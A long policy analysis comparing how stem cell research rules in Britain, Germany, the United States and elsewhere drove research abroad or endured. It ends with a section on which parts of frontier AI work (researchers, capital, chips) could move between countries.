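Britain's share rose partly because the American share fell short, which raises other countries' shares even if they do no extra work. The American share was 36 percent instead of the expected 46. If scientists elsewhere had carried on as expected, each of their countries' shares would have risen by about 19 percent. Britain's normal share was around 6 percent, judging by Vakili and colleagues' count of RNAi papers, so it would have gained about one point this way. The remaining gain of about four points would have to come from British policy, money or skill.

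The advantage looks much smaller in Vakili and colleagues' later count, where Britain had 8 percent of hESC publications through 2010 and 6 percent of RNAi publications. Because countries with restrictive laws published unusually little on hESCs, Britain's share would have risen from 6 percent to about 7 without any additional British research. The remaining percentage point could be rounding error. Britain may have started early before other countries caught up. Levine's broader definition, which includes papers that cited Thomson without using the cells, may also have favored Britain.

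It is hard to say how much of the early lead came from licensing. Levine notes that the four countries with the largest gains all allowed scientists to derive lines from both leftover and cloned embryos, and that all four governments also funded the research. These countries therefore don't show what permission achieves without government funding. The closest case is the United States, where derivation was legal in most states but could not get federal funding. Its ten-point shortfall suggests that legality alone was not enough.

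From 2002, Australia allowed researchers to derive stem cell lines from leftover embryos but prohibited cloning embryos for research. In late 2006 it replaced the cloning ban with strict oversight. Its gain was the smallest of the five countries. That fits the idea that permissive law helps, but a small gain in one country is weak evidence.

British biologists also had a head start. They had produced the first IVF baby in 1978, taken part in the discovery of mouse embryonic stem cells in 1981 and cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. With this record, Britain would probably have done well in hESC research under any law that allowed it. The research groups that joined Roger Pedersen's consortium in Cambridge, for example, were already working in Britain.

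Licensing may have helped by settling what was legal. Levine observes that the countries that fell short had all had long political disputes, whatever rules they adopted. Japan permitted derivation, but scientists there complained of bureaucratic obstacles to acceptable projects. Pedersen could not find out whether his privately funded work in San Francisco had to move off campus, whereas the HFEA would have told him in a few months. This explanation is plausible, but Japan supports it only weakly because the country also lagged in RNAi.

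Other specialists questioned the comparison itself. According to Gawrylewski's *Policies stymie stem cell progress*, Brian Salter of King's College London pointed out that Levine's count ignores patents, clinical rules and the standing of journals. Lori Knowles of the University of Alberta wanted to know how many researchers each country had. These are fair objections to the count as a measure of national success, but they weaken less the narrower conclusion that Britain's licensing system did not stop it from producing at least its normal share of the research.

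### Germany's ban and its cutoff date

Germany has banned the derivation of embryonic stem cells since its Embryo Protection Act took effect in 1991. The act did not ban importing cells derived abroad, which German scientists soon wanted to do. After a long debate, the German parliament passed the Stem Cell Act in June 2002.

The Bundestag's *Act ensuring protection of embryos* (2002) bans importing and using embryonic stem cells in principle but allows approved research on older lines. One of its stated aims is "to prevent demand in Germany" from causing new lines to be derived. German lawmakers were worried about a different kind of leakage from the one that worries critics of unilateral limits. If German laboratories ordered new lines from Israel, embryos would be destroyed there on Germany's behalf. The act therefore admitted only lines that existed before January 1, 2002, because later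 German orders could not have led to their creation.

Bush had used the same reasoning, but his rule governed only federal grants. In Germany a scientist needs a permit to import or use embryonic stem cells. The Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, issues the permit after a central ethics committee reviews the application. Anyone who imports or uses the cells without a permit can be imprisoned for up to three years.

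About a year after the law took effect, the agency had approved just five import applications (Stafford, in *Stem cells trickle into Germany*). Some people took this as a sign that leading German scientists were taking their work elsewhere. It might equally mean that few German laboratories wanted the cells, or that interested laboratories were still preparing their applications.

The law also made foreign collaboration legally risky. Stafford reports in *Germany drafts stem cell plan* that a study for the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of science, warned that helping colleagues abroad to produce the cells would be illegal. Under German criminal law, a person who assists from inside Germany can be punished even if the act is legal where it takes place. Someone in Germany who emailed advice to a laboratory in Haifa could therefore commit a crime even though the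 laboratory's work was legal in Israel.

Moving abroad did not necessarily remove the legal risk. The Scientist's *DFG seeks to clarify stem cell rules* describes a legal opinion that advised professors in particular to be careful. Professors at German universities are usually civil servants, and German criminal law can cover what officials do on duty in other countries. A professor on sabbatical might therefore risk prosecution for work that a young researcher who had resigned and emigrated could do without that risk.

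Germans therefore risked prosecution if they used the Americans' most common ways around restrictions, which were finding a private sponsor or working on a new line with a foreign partner. Stafford's *Stem cell collaboration illegal* suggested that leaving the country might be the only legal way for a German scientist to produce the cells. The evidence that many did leave consists mostly of news reports about individuals, such as DW's *German Scientists Go Abroad to Pursue Stem Cell Research*.

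The publication counts are more useful, though their results differ. In Vakili and colleagues' data, Germany produced 4 percent of hESC publications but 7 percent of RNAi publications. On a total of 1,847 papers, that is a shortfall of roughly 55 over twelve years. Levine's earlier count found no statistically significant German shortfall. His wider definition would include German work on mouse cells or adult stem cells that cited Thomson, so the law may have steered German biologists toward related topics. Neither count shows whether German emigrants published any of the missing papers abroad.

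Scientists complained that the permitted lines were aging. Two years after the act took effect, Oliver Brüstle, one of Germany's best-known stem cell researchers, argued that German scientists could not cooperate properly with foreign colleagues unless the act changed (Stafford, *Law hinders German research*).

On April 11, 2008, the Bundestag voted 346 to 228 to move the cutoff date to May 1, 2007, according to The Scientist's *Germany eases stem cell law*. Members rejected motions to ban the research entirely or to abolish the date. BioEdge's *Germany liberalises stem cell law* reported that the number of usable lines rose from 40 to 500, though many listed lines may have been hard to obtain, as Americans had found with Bush's registry.

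The new date was also in the past, so lawmakers could still claim that no embryos had been destroyed to meet German demand. That argument works only if foreign laboratories don't expect the date to move again, because a laboratory that did would have a reason to derive lines for future German customers. The Bundestag has not moved the date since.

The reform also reduced the legal risk of working abroad. The current text, reproduced in lexmea's *Stammzellgesetz*, punishes unlicensed use only when the cells are in Germany, so a German scientist can now study a newer line in a foreign laboratory without breaking the Stem Cell Act. Derivation remains a crime under the older law, so helping with it from Germany is still risky.

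### An embryo sent to Mexico

Jurisdiction shopping is easiest to see in medicine, where a doctor can go abroad to perform a single procedure and return the same week. The best-known case concerns mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. They contain a little of their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause muscle weakness, loss of sight or death in early childhood. Mitochondrial replacement puts the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg, which supplies healthy mitochondria.

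In April 2016 a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system, gave birth to a boy after this procedure. John Zhang of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York led the team. He told reporters that he had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there.

Most of the procedure took place in New York. Zhang's team moved the chromosomes from the woman's egg into a donor egg there, fertilized it and froze the resulting embryo. It then sent the embryo to an affiliated clinic in Mexico, where doctors transferred it to her uterus. The laboratory, the equipment and most of the expertise stayed in Manhattan.

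Zhang avoided a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule that required doctors to get the agency's permission before trying such techniques on patients. This was closer to licensing than to a ban, but the FDA had not cleared the technique for trials. People often blame the case on a later rider that stops the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Congress passed that rider in December 2015, but the child was born the following April, so the pregnancy must have begun by the summer of 2015.

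Mexico had federal regulations on assisted reproduction, and legal scholars there later argued that these allow experimental procedures only as a treatment for infertility, which was not this couple's problem. If they are right, Zhang benefited from weak enforcement rather than permissive law. A country where such work is possible can also ban it later. In 2003 Zhang and Chinese colleagues reported a pregnancy in Guangzhou after a related procedure, but none of the fetuses survived, and China then prohibited the technique.

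In 2017, after the Mexican case became public, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure. His company then worked with a fertility clinic in Kyiv, which used a version of the technique to treat infertility. The procedure could move again because it needed only a competent IVF laboratory and a willing host.

In Britain, by contrast, the HFEA had licensed research by 2010 on moving the nuclear DNA of a fertilized egg into a donor egg. Some of the resulting embryos developed in the laboratory for six to eight days, but using them to start a pregnancy was illegal. According to the HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023), a 2008 act had already allowed for regulations that would permit treatment. Parliament approved those regulations in 2015, and in 2017 the HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle, where each patient needs separate approval.

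In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven of the 22 women it had begun treating had given birth to eight children, including a pair of identical twins. Faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16 percent of the total. In the boy born in 2016, it ranged from about 2 to 9 percent depending on the tissue.

The procedure in Mexico produced a child years before Britain's program did, but it produced much less knowledge, because there was one patient and the parents declined further testing of the boy's mitochondria unless he needed it medically. In Newcastle, doctors are following the development of several children treated in the same way, and they reported results for the women who did not become pregnant as well as those who did. Speed might matter more to a family with no other option, but the Mexican case was a poor substitute for a trial of the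 technique's safety.

Little American research moved abroad in either case. The Newcastle team had worked on the technique for years under British licenses, and it was not there because of American rules. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon had developed the chromosome transfer method in monkeys by 2009 and wanted to test it in patients, but those American trials did not happen. They belong mostly in D, the research lost at home, while the embryo sent to Mexico adds one procedure to F.

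### Japanese companies in India and Thailand

Companies have also taken the clinical stage of stem cell work abroad. Sleeboom-Faulkner (2025), in *Regulatory Brokerage and Regulatory Cascades*, describes a center that Japanese scientists and companies helped set up in Chennai, India, in 2005. Its founder, a heart surgeon at a Japanese university, commuted between the two countries. The center prepared stem cells for Indian hospitals and left them to seek any permission they needed. India had guidelines, but the national committee meant to approve treatments did not work well. Sleeboom-Faulkner considers the difference in regulation crucial to the center's business, though differences in wealth, healthcare and scientific development also played a part.

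A country with looser rules may still refuse to be lenient with foreign companies. Kawasaki Heavy Industries wanted to test a robot that processes stem cells and thought Japan's rules were too slow. In 2012 it signed an agreement with Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, with help from a Japanese government-backed agency. The university got advanced equipment, but its scientists insisted that Thai regulators would not give the company special treatment, since a reputation for lax rules would hurt their own work.

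Japan loosened its own rules for such treatments in 2013, after a campaign by scientists and industry. Sleeboom-Faulkner attributes this partly to competition with other countries. If she is right, the difference in rules put pressure on Japan, the stricter country, to change its law, and counting only the work that left Japan would miss that effect.

### Human-monkey embryos in China

Basic research is harder to divide into steps that can be done in different countries. In 2021 a team led by Juan Carlos Izpisúa Belmonte of the Salk Institute in California and Weizhi Ji of Kunming University of Science and Technology in China reported putting human stem cells into monkey embryos. The long-term aim of such work is to grow human organs in animals. Izpisúa Belmonte's group had already tried pigs, whose embryos accepted few human cells, and hoped to learn why by using a species more closely related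 to humans.

The researchers injected 25 human cells into each of 132 macaque embryos six days after fertilization and kept the embryos in dishes. A day later they found human cells in all of them. After ten days 103 embryos were still developing, but only three survived to day 19. The team did not transfer any of the embryos to a monkey's uterus.

The experiments took place in China. Estrella Núñez, a biologist at the Catholic University of Murcia in Spain who worked on the project, told *El País* in 2019 that the team had gone there to avoid legal problems. Spanish and American rules were both possible obstacles. Since 2015 the NIH had refused to fund experiments that put human stem cells into very early animal embryos. Privately funded work remained legal, as it had under the Bush policy.

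European law was less clear. *Mending the Gaps* (2022), a comparison of 46 European countries, found that almost half prohibit some kind of human-animal hybrid or chimera, an organism with cells from both species. Many of these laws mention only mixing human and animal eggs, sperm or embryos, so it is unclear whether they cover adding human stem cells to an animal embryo. A scientist might go abroad to avoid that uncertainty even if a court would have allowed the experiment.

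But Kunming offered more than permissive rules. Ji's institute had a large supply of monkeys, and in 2019 his group had reported keeping monkey embryos alive in a dish for up to 20 days, which few laboratories could do. Izpisúa Belmonte might well have needed Ji as a partner even if the NIH had been willing to fund the work.

The experiment could conceivably have been done in the United States, which has several large primate research centers. But those centers depend heavily on NIH money, so a private donor would have had to pay for separate facilities and animals, much as hESC laboratories had to buy second incubators. Because monkeys cost far more than incubators, the funding limit may have pushed this experiment abroad more strongly than the 2001 rule pushed ordinary cell research.

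Izpisúa Belmonte kept his laboratory in California while the experiments ran in Kunming. The work moved without him because Kunming already had a capable team. A country without Ji's monkeys and methods could not have attracted the work by relaxing its rules.

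## Why some stem cell compromises lasted and others did not

A scientist deciding whether to move abroad, buy a second incubator or wait has to guess how long the rule at home will last. That was easy in Britain, where the law has forbidden growing a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first, since 1990. Parliament has never changed that limit. In the United States, the federal government loosened its funding rules in 2000, tightened them in 2001 and loosened them again in 2009. A judge blocked the funding in 2010, and the NIH stopped accepting new cell lines in January 2026.

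### How a committee arrived at 14 days

In 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, the British government appointed a 16-member committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules for IVF and embryo research. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) uses newly released government files to reconstruct how the committee reached its decision. When the committee met in November 1983 to discuss embryo research, its first document was a count of the letters received so far: 284 against experiments on embryos, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and eight in favor of IVF.

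Most members of the Warnock Committee wanted to allow some research, so they needed to set a point at which it had to stop. The table combines the options in the committee's papers with the evidence described in its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

| Day after fertilization | What happens | Who favored stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | Embryo begins to implant in the womb | Some groups that gave evidence |
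| 11–12 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | Last day before the primitive streak usually appears | British Medical Association |
| 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22–23 | Neural tube begins to close | Some of those who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The committee acknowledged that biology did not determine where to set the limit, because development is continuous and no stage is more important than another. It still wanted a precise limit "in order to allay public anxiety." It based the limit on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about 15 days and marks the start of the embryo's development as an individual. Before then, an embryo can still split into twins. The 14-day limit falls just before the streak appears, and it also suited those who wanted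 research to stop around the end of implantation.

Officials had warned the committee against basing a limit on how long an embryo could be kept alive, since a technical advance could remove the reason for it. Franklin shows that the committee's papers contained a biological distinction to use instead. Most cells of the early embryo go on to form the placenta and membranes, and only a small group, which the papers called "the embryo proper," becomes the fetus. This let members treat the first two weeks differently without agreeing on when life begins, which they had already decided was partly a matter of belief. Even so, seven of the 16 members dissented on some part of the proposals for embryo research, and four of those seven objected to creating embryos for research.

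Warnock thought the 14-day limit could have been slightly different, but that a workable law needed a fixed number. Cook quotes her in *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." An inspector can check the date of fertilization in a laboratory's log, but could not have checked whether a laboratory was complying with a rule against causing embryos pain.

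Parliament did not accept the compromise immediately. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In April 1990, the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research under the limit and licensing system that the committee had recommended.

### How the limit spread

Britain made the 14-day limit on embryo research famous, but an American government report on IVF had proposed it in 1979, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*. The United States never made it law, although American scientists still follow it. By 2017 the limit was law in more than a dozen countries, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017), and scientists elsewhere observed it as a guideline.

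A British scientist who wanted to study a 16-day embryo had few obvious places to move the work. The loosest rules may have been in the United States, where a privately funded laboratory in many states could legally have done the experiment. The main obstacle there was professional guidelines.

Until recently, scientists could not have broken the 14-day limit, because they could not keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days (Greely 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reported keeping embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and they ended their experiments to respect the limit.

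The professional guidelines changed soon afterward. In 2016, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many institutions and journals follow, had prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. In 2021 it removed that prohibition without proposing a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country and said that specialist reviewers could consider such projects where they were legal and had broad public support. British law did not change, but American scientists lost the clearest professional rule against going further.

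### The proposals for 28 and 30 days

In November 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the 14-day limit. Its chief executive explained why in a speech, *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*. The HFEA saw good arguments for allowing research up to 28 days, the limit the Health Council of the Netherlands had recommended in 2023. Scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks, when some pregnancies fail and some congenital conditions begin. Some people who accept embryo research told the HFEA to wait until scientists had learned more from the first 14 days. The HFEA replied that later embryos would answer different questions, and that it was ethical to learn as much as possible from each donated embryo.

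The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, recommended an upper limit of 30 days in its own review, published on December 8. This would give researchers more scope to study the closing of the neural tube and the first stages of organ formation. Both bodies would keep a legal maximum but end the automatic right to use all of it. Under the Nuffield proposal, a scientist who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a particular number of days. The HFEA would write that number into the license, so an inspector could still check compliance by counting the days.

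In 1984, some people who thought only the capacity for pain mattered suggested a limit based on when the neural tube begins to close, minus a few days for safety. Either new limit would fall about a week after closure begins, without that safety margin. That doesn't imply that a 30-day embryo feels pain. The Warnock Committee already reported a general belief that the nervous system starts working much later.

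Greely suggests setting the limit by scientific need instead. Researchers can study older embryos from miscarriages and abortions, but they can rarely obtain any from the first four or five weeks. This explains why so many proposals end up near 28 days. This argument would not persuade someone who thinks the embryo's own development should determine the limit.

The evidence on public opinion is limited. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes discussions with more than 200 people, about 100 of whom attended a six-session "citizens' summit" in early 2026. Most summit participants wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it, and the organizers did not ask them to vote on an option. Participants also said research must stop before an embryo could feel pain.

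Opponents prefer to cite an HFEA consultation from 2023. LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026), an article by the campaign group Right to Life UK, reports that 4,429 of 4,563 members of the public (97 percent) opposed a change that would have let ministers and Parliament alter the law more easily, including the 14-day limit. When organizations and other respondents are included, 4,520 of 5,345 were opposed, so only 91 of those 782 other respondents (12 percent) were. The 85-point gap between the two groups mostly shows how much the result depends on who chooses to reply. The question was also more about how the law is changed than about the limit itself.

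Parliament would have to pass any extension, and opponents have been urging the government to reject the idea.

### Two vetoes, a new president and a lawsuit

The American limit applied to federal money rather than to the age of an embryo, and most members of Congress wanted to relax it well before it ended. The House in 2005 and the Senate in 2006 passed a bill to fund research on stem cell lines from leftover IVF embryos, regardless of when the lines were derived. Bush vetoed it in July 2006, the first veto of his presidency. The House voted 235 to 193 to override him, 51 votes short of the required two thirds. Congress passed a similar bill in 2007, and he vetoed that too.

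President Obama revoked Bush's policy in March 2009, seven weeks after taking office, by an executive order that needed no vote in Congress. That July, the NIH issued new guidelines that dropped the 2001 cutoff date and instead based funding eligibility on where the embryo had come from and whether the donors had properly consented.

A month later, opponents sued. In the case that became *Sherley v. Sebelius*, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who both worked with adult stem cells, argued that the guidelines broke the Dickey-Wicker amendment, the spending rider that bars federal money for research in which embryos are destroyed. They said they had a right to sue because hESC researchers would compete with them for grants.

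The case depended on the meaning of "research." The NIH treated deriving a stem cell line, which it could not fund, as separate from later experiments on the cells, which it could. On August 23, 2010, Judge Royce Lamberth rejected that distinction. He reasoned that nobody can do hESC research without first destroying an embryo, so the derivation and the later experiments are parts of the same research. He ordered the government to stop funding hESC research.

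An appeals court suspended Lamberth's order after 17 days and overturned it 2–1 in April 2011. The majority found the rider ambiguous and the NIH's reading reasonable, partly because Congress had kept renewing the same wording knowing that the NIH was funding hESC research. Lamberth then ruled for the government, and the case ended in January 2013 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

The interruption was short, but scientists worked for more than three years without knowing how the case would end. In late 2010, while the appeal was pending, Aaron Levine surveyed more than 370 American stem cell scientists for *Policy Uncertainty and the Conduct of Stem Cell Research* (2011). Many who worked with hESCs said the uncertainty had affected their research, for instance by delaying new projects. A smaller but considerable share of those who worked with other stem cells also reported effects,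 probably because many laboratories used several kinds of cell and paid for them from the same grants.

The survey can't show how much research the country lost, because scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to answer and delayed projects may have been finished later. But the answers fit the publication record from 2001, when American output fell before Bush's rule could have had much effect. In both cases, scientists seem to have responded to the prospect of a restriction as well as the restriction itself.

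### The pause of January 2026

On January 23, 2026, the NIH stopped reviewing applications to add lines to its registry and asked for comments on whether other methods could replace hESCs. Scientists may still use federal money for research on the 503 lines already on the registry. More than 200 of those lines carry mutations linked to diseases.

The pause will probably have little immediate effect, because applications had been declining and the NIH had approved its last line in December 2023. The agency's spending on hESC research had leveled off after 2019, while spending on iPS cells kept rising. Officials presented the pause as scientific progress. In the NIH announcement, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spoke of moving "beyond practices becoming obsolete," and his deputy said that Americans deserved better alternatives to embryonic cells.

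Research societies worried about what might come next. The ISSCR replied that iPS cells do not replace hESCs, which are still the benchmark for them. It pointed to late-stage trials of hESC-based treatments for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy, and said the field needed stable policy to finish them. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, also asked the NIH to lift the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*).

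The ISSCR also argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed," as quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. This is clearly right about the 503 existing lines, but it does not account for Bush's argument that federal grants would encourage people to derive more.

In its *Public Comment* (2026), the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion research group, asked the NIH to end all hESC funding. It argued that iPS cells have made using embryos unnecessary, and that many patients may refuse treatments made from embryos. It noted that trials using iPS cells had grown in number since 2019, while those using hESCs had tapered off.

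The NIH closed its request for comments on April 24, and does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

### The rider that nobody removed

The United States also has a rule about as old as the British one. Congress first passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment in January 1996 and has renewed it every year since, under presidents and majorities of both parties. Obama signed a spending law containing it on March 11, 2009, two days after he revoked Bush's policy. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress at the time.

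The rider is hard to remove, though few people would call it a consensus. To remove it, opponents would need the House, the Senate and the president to accept a spending bill without it, and the government needs spending bills to keep operating. Legislators usually start from the previous year's text, so keeping the rider takes no effort, while removing it means arguing over embryos during budget negotiations.

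The rider was also more acceptable to both sides than its wording suggests. Critics of the research could say that no federal money paid for the destruction of embryos. The 1999 legal opinion still let supporters get federal grants to study the cells, and they could use private or state money to derive them. If Lamberth's interpretation had survived, supporters would have lost those grants and had a much stronger reason to attack the rider itself.

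The amendment lasted, but it gave scientists little certainty about their funding because presidents and judges kept changing what it meant in practice.

### What the lasting rules had in common

People who admire the British system have several explanations for its success. One can check them against the other rules:

| Rule | How to tell if work is allowed | Who can change the rule | Did it restrict feasible work at first? | What happened |
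|---|---|---|---|---|
| British 14-day limit (1990) | Count the days | Parliament | No | Unchanged |
| Dickey-Wicker (1996) | Ask whether the research destroys an embryo | Congress and the president | Yes | Renewed every year |
| Bush funding limit (2001) | Check when derivation began | The president | Yes | Revoked in 2009 |
| German limit on imported lines (2002) | Check when the line was derived | Parliament | Yes | Date moved in 2008 |
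| NIH guidelines (2009) | Check the embryo's source and the donors' consent | The president or the NIH | Yes, but less than the Bush limit | New lines on hold since January 2026 |

**A line anyone can check** can't be enough on its own to make a compromise last, because a clear limit is as easy to repeal as a vague one. Bush's cutoff was precise to the minute and Germany's to the day, and both had changed by the end of the decade. Dickey-Wicker's wording was vague enough that lawyers argued over it for years, but it is still law. A limit that can be checked is easier to enforce, and it may help keep the public's trust. According to a passage from the Nuffield review quoted by LifeNews, many participants in the public discussions saw the 14-day rule as a strong basis for accepting the science.

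The table gives more support to the explanation that compromises lasted because they were written into statute. The two American policies that depended on the president or an agency were the least stable, because one election could put an opponent in charge of them. While Bush was in office, though, his veto protected his policy from majorities in both houses. Statutes are harder to change because more people have to agree, which helped Dickey-Wicker as much as it helped the British limit. But a statute didn't stop the German parliament from moving its cutoff date after six years. And American scientists have kept to the 14-day limit without a statute, so professional norms can partly substitute for one, at least while few people are able to break them.

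**A standing regulator** may help a compromise last. Britain has the HFEA, while no American agency licenses privately funded embryo research. A regulator can deal with a difficult project by adding a condition to its license, so each new technique does not become a national argument. Thompson describes Warnock's "essential bargain" as letting scientists work as long as somebody regulated them tightly. But Dickey-Wicker lasted without a regulator, and Germany had one when it moved its cutoff date. A regulator may also start to see the limit as an obstacle, as the HFEA now does. A regulator probably matters most for rules that permit controversial work, because the public has to trust that scientists are following them.

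Parliament has been able to keep the 14-day limit while amending many of the rules around it. It permitted embryo research on serious disease in 2001, passed a major revision of the act in 2008 and allowed mitochondrial treatment in 2015. People may now store embryos for up to 55 years. A House of Commons committee re-examined the whole approach in 2005 and found it still "the most ethically sound and pragmatic solution," according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

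These changes gave scientists much of what they wanted without changing the 14-day limit. If derivation for disease research had remained unlawful after 2001, British stem cell scientists might have attacked the whole act. Parliament could change the list of purposes by regulation, but it needs a new act to change the 14-day limit. This probably helped the compromise last, since critics could see that the limit, which they cared about most, was the hardest part to change. It also explains why they objected when the HFEA asked for a more flexible law.

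Franklin describes the British arrangement as a social contract in which scientists may do controversial research under strict surveillance backed by criminal law. The arrangement appealed to the many people who were uneasy about the research but did not want to ban it. People who consider embryo research to be killing never accepted it, and they still campaign against it.

Bush's policy also gave something to each side. Supporters got federal money for research on existing lines, and critics got a guarantee that the money would not reward further destruction of embryos. But most of the eligible lines never became available, and federal grants could not fund work on the better lines that appeared later, so the policy became less valuable to supporters each year. Britain's compromise became more valuable to scientists as Parliament added permitted research purposes and laboratories learned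 to do more within the 14-day limit. A compromise seems to need terms that stay valuable to both sides as the science changes, which are harder to find than terms both sides can accept at the start.

Five rules are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, and the countries also differ in other ways. Abortion, for example, divides American parties much more than British ones, which alone could explain some of the American reversals.

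### Whether the 14-day rule cost anything

The British rule may have lasted only because it prevented nothing, in which case these explanations might not matter. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, made this argument in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* when the Nuffield review appeared. She pointed out that nobody could keep embryos alive for close to 14 days when Britain adopted the limit, so it hardly restricted scientists. Once they came close to reaching it, they began asking for an extension. She wonders whether the rule was ever a moral constraint or merely "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept."

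For about 26 years after 1990, the 14-day limit on embryo research gave scientists no reason to complain or leave the country, so those years provide almost no evidence about whether it could have held back research that they were able to do.

Opponents of embryo research might also have overturned the compromise. They objected to it from the start because it made destroying embryos for research lawful in the first two weeks. They had come close to a ban in 1985 and had reason to keep trying. The fact that the limit left scientists room to work does not explain why Parliament turned these opponents down in 1990 and again in later debates. Their failure is better evidence that the compromise was sustained by the rest of the British system, including the licensing and criminal penalties, which applied to actual experiments from the beginning.

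The slack also helped the Warnock Committee reach an agreement. Many people feared that scientists would one day grow a child entirely in the laboratory. The committee could answer that this was far in the future, and that growing any embryo past 14 days should be a crime in any case. No scientist had to give up an experiment as a result. A committee starting today would face researchers with methods, grants and plans for day 15, and would probably find it harder to agree on the same limit.

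The rule's real test began in 2016, and the results so far are mixed. The limit has held for ten years, during which some laboratories might have been able to exceed it. Scientists in Kunming have kept monkey embryos alive to day 20, which suggests that human embryos could survive longer too, though nobody can know how well without trying. But calls for an extension began almost as soon as the limit started to matter, and the national regulator and a leading ethics body have now joined them. This is roughly what one would expect from Smajdor's argument.

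Among the rules that restricted feasible work from the start, Bush's limit and Germany's original cutoff date each lasted less than eight years. Dickey-Wicker has lasted longer, probably because scientists could get around it with private and state money. Like the slack in the British limit, that money reduced the burden on the people most likely to fight the rule. If that is why it lasted, a limit that lets some of the work continue elsewhere may last longer than one that stops it completely, although it also prevents less.

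If Britain extended its limit to 30 days, scientists would have about two more weeks of development to study before the law constrained them again, because published work on human embryos in culture stops at around day 14. After 1990, they took about 26 years to come close to the 14-day limit. They would start work under the new limit with far better methods, and they would know that Parliament had already extended the limit once.

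## Which parts of frontier AI work can move

AI research looks far more mobile than stem cell research. An AI researcher in San Francisco can run an experiment on computers in Norway and offer the finished model to a customer in Brazil, while an embryologist has to be in the same building as the embryo. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to jurisdictions with looser rules, but he gives no example of one that did.

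A frontier AI company needs researchers, capital, chips, electricity and customers, and some of these are much harder to find elsewhere than others.

### Researchers and capital

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India or Germany, the next two countries in a count that leaves out China.

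Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that 59 percent of researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI, worked at American institutions and 11 percent at Chinese ones. By the 2022 conference, the American share had fallen to 42 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 28 percent.

Few of the researchers behind China's gain seem to have left American jobs. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had studied in China as undergraduates and then worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Most stayed through visa delays, pandemic travel restrictions and a series of espionage cases, many of which collapsed. China's share seems to have grown mainly because more young researchers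 stayed in China.

This shows how firmly researchers stay put when nobody forbids their work, but they might behave quite differently under a ban. A few departures can also matter a great deal, as they did in stem cell research. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and many American startups now build on Chinese models such as its Kimi series.

An AI researcher with a visa and a job offer can move within months and, unlike some biologists, has no mouse colony to ship. Stanford HAI's figures show that average net arrivals of these researchers in the United States fell from about 325 a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. If the United States tightened its rules now, a smaller loss of researchers would turn that net inflow into a net outflow than a few years ago.

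Capital is even more concentrated. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026). California alone received $218 billion. The comparison leaves out government money, so it probably understates China's spending.

The federal government matters much less as a funder of AI research than it did as a funder of stem cell research. Stanford HAI puts federal AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024, a fourteenth of what private investors spent in 2025. An NIH grant also tied a biologist to an American laboratory, whereas an investor can back a company in London as easily as one in San Francisco.

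That applies only to money that hasn't been spent yet. Five large technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and planned to invest about 75 percent more in 2026, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Much of this money becomes buildings and equipment, which the companies can't resell without a loss.

### Chips and electricity

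Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips in data centers. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's capacity, but Epoch AI notes that a company may build its data centers in another country, so this figure does not show where the capacity is located.

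Chips are small and valuable, so they are easy to ship. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.)

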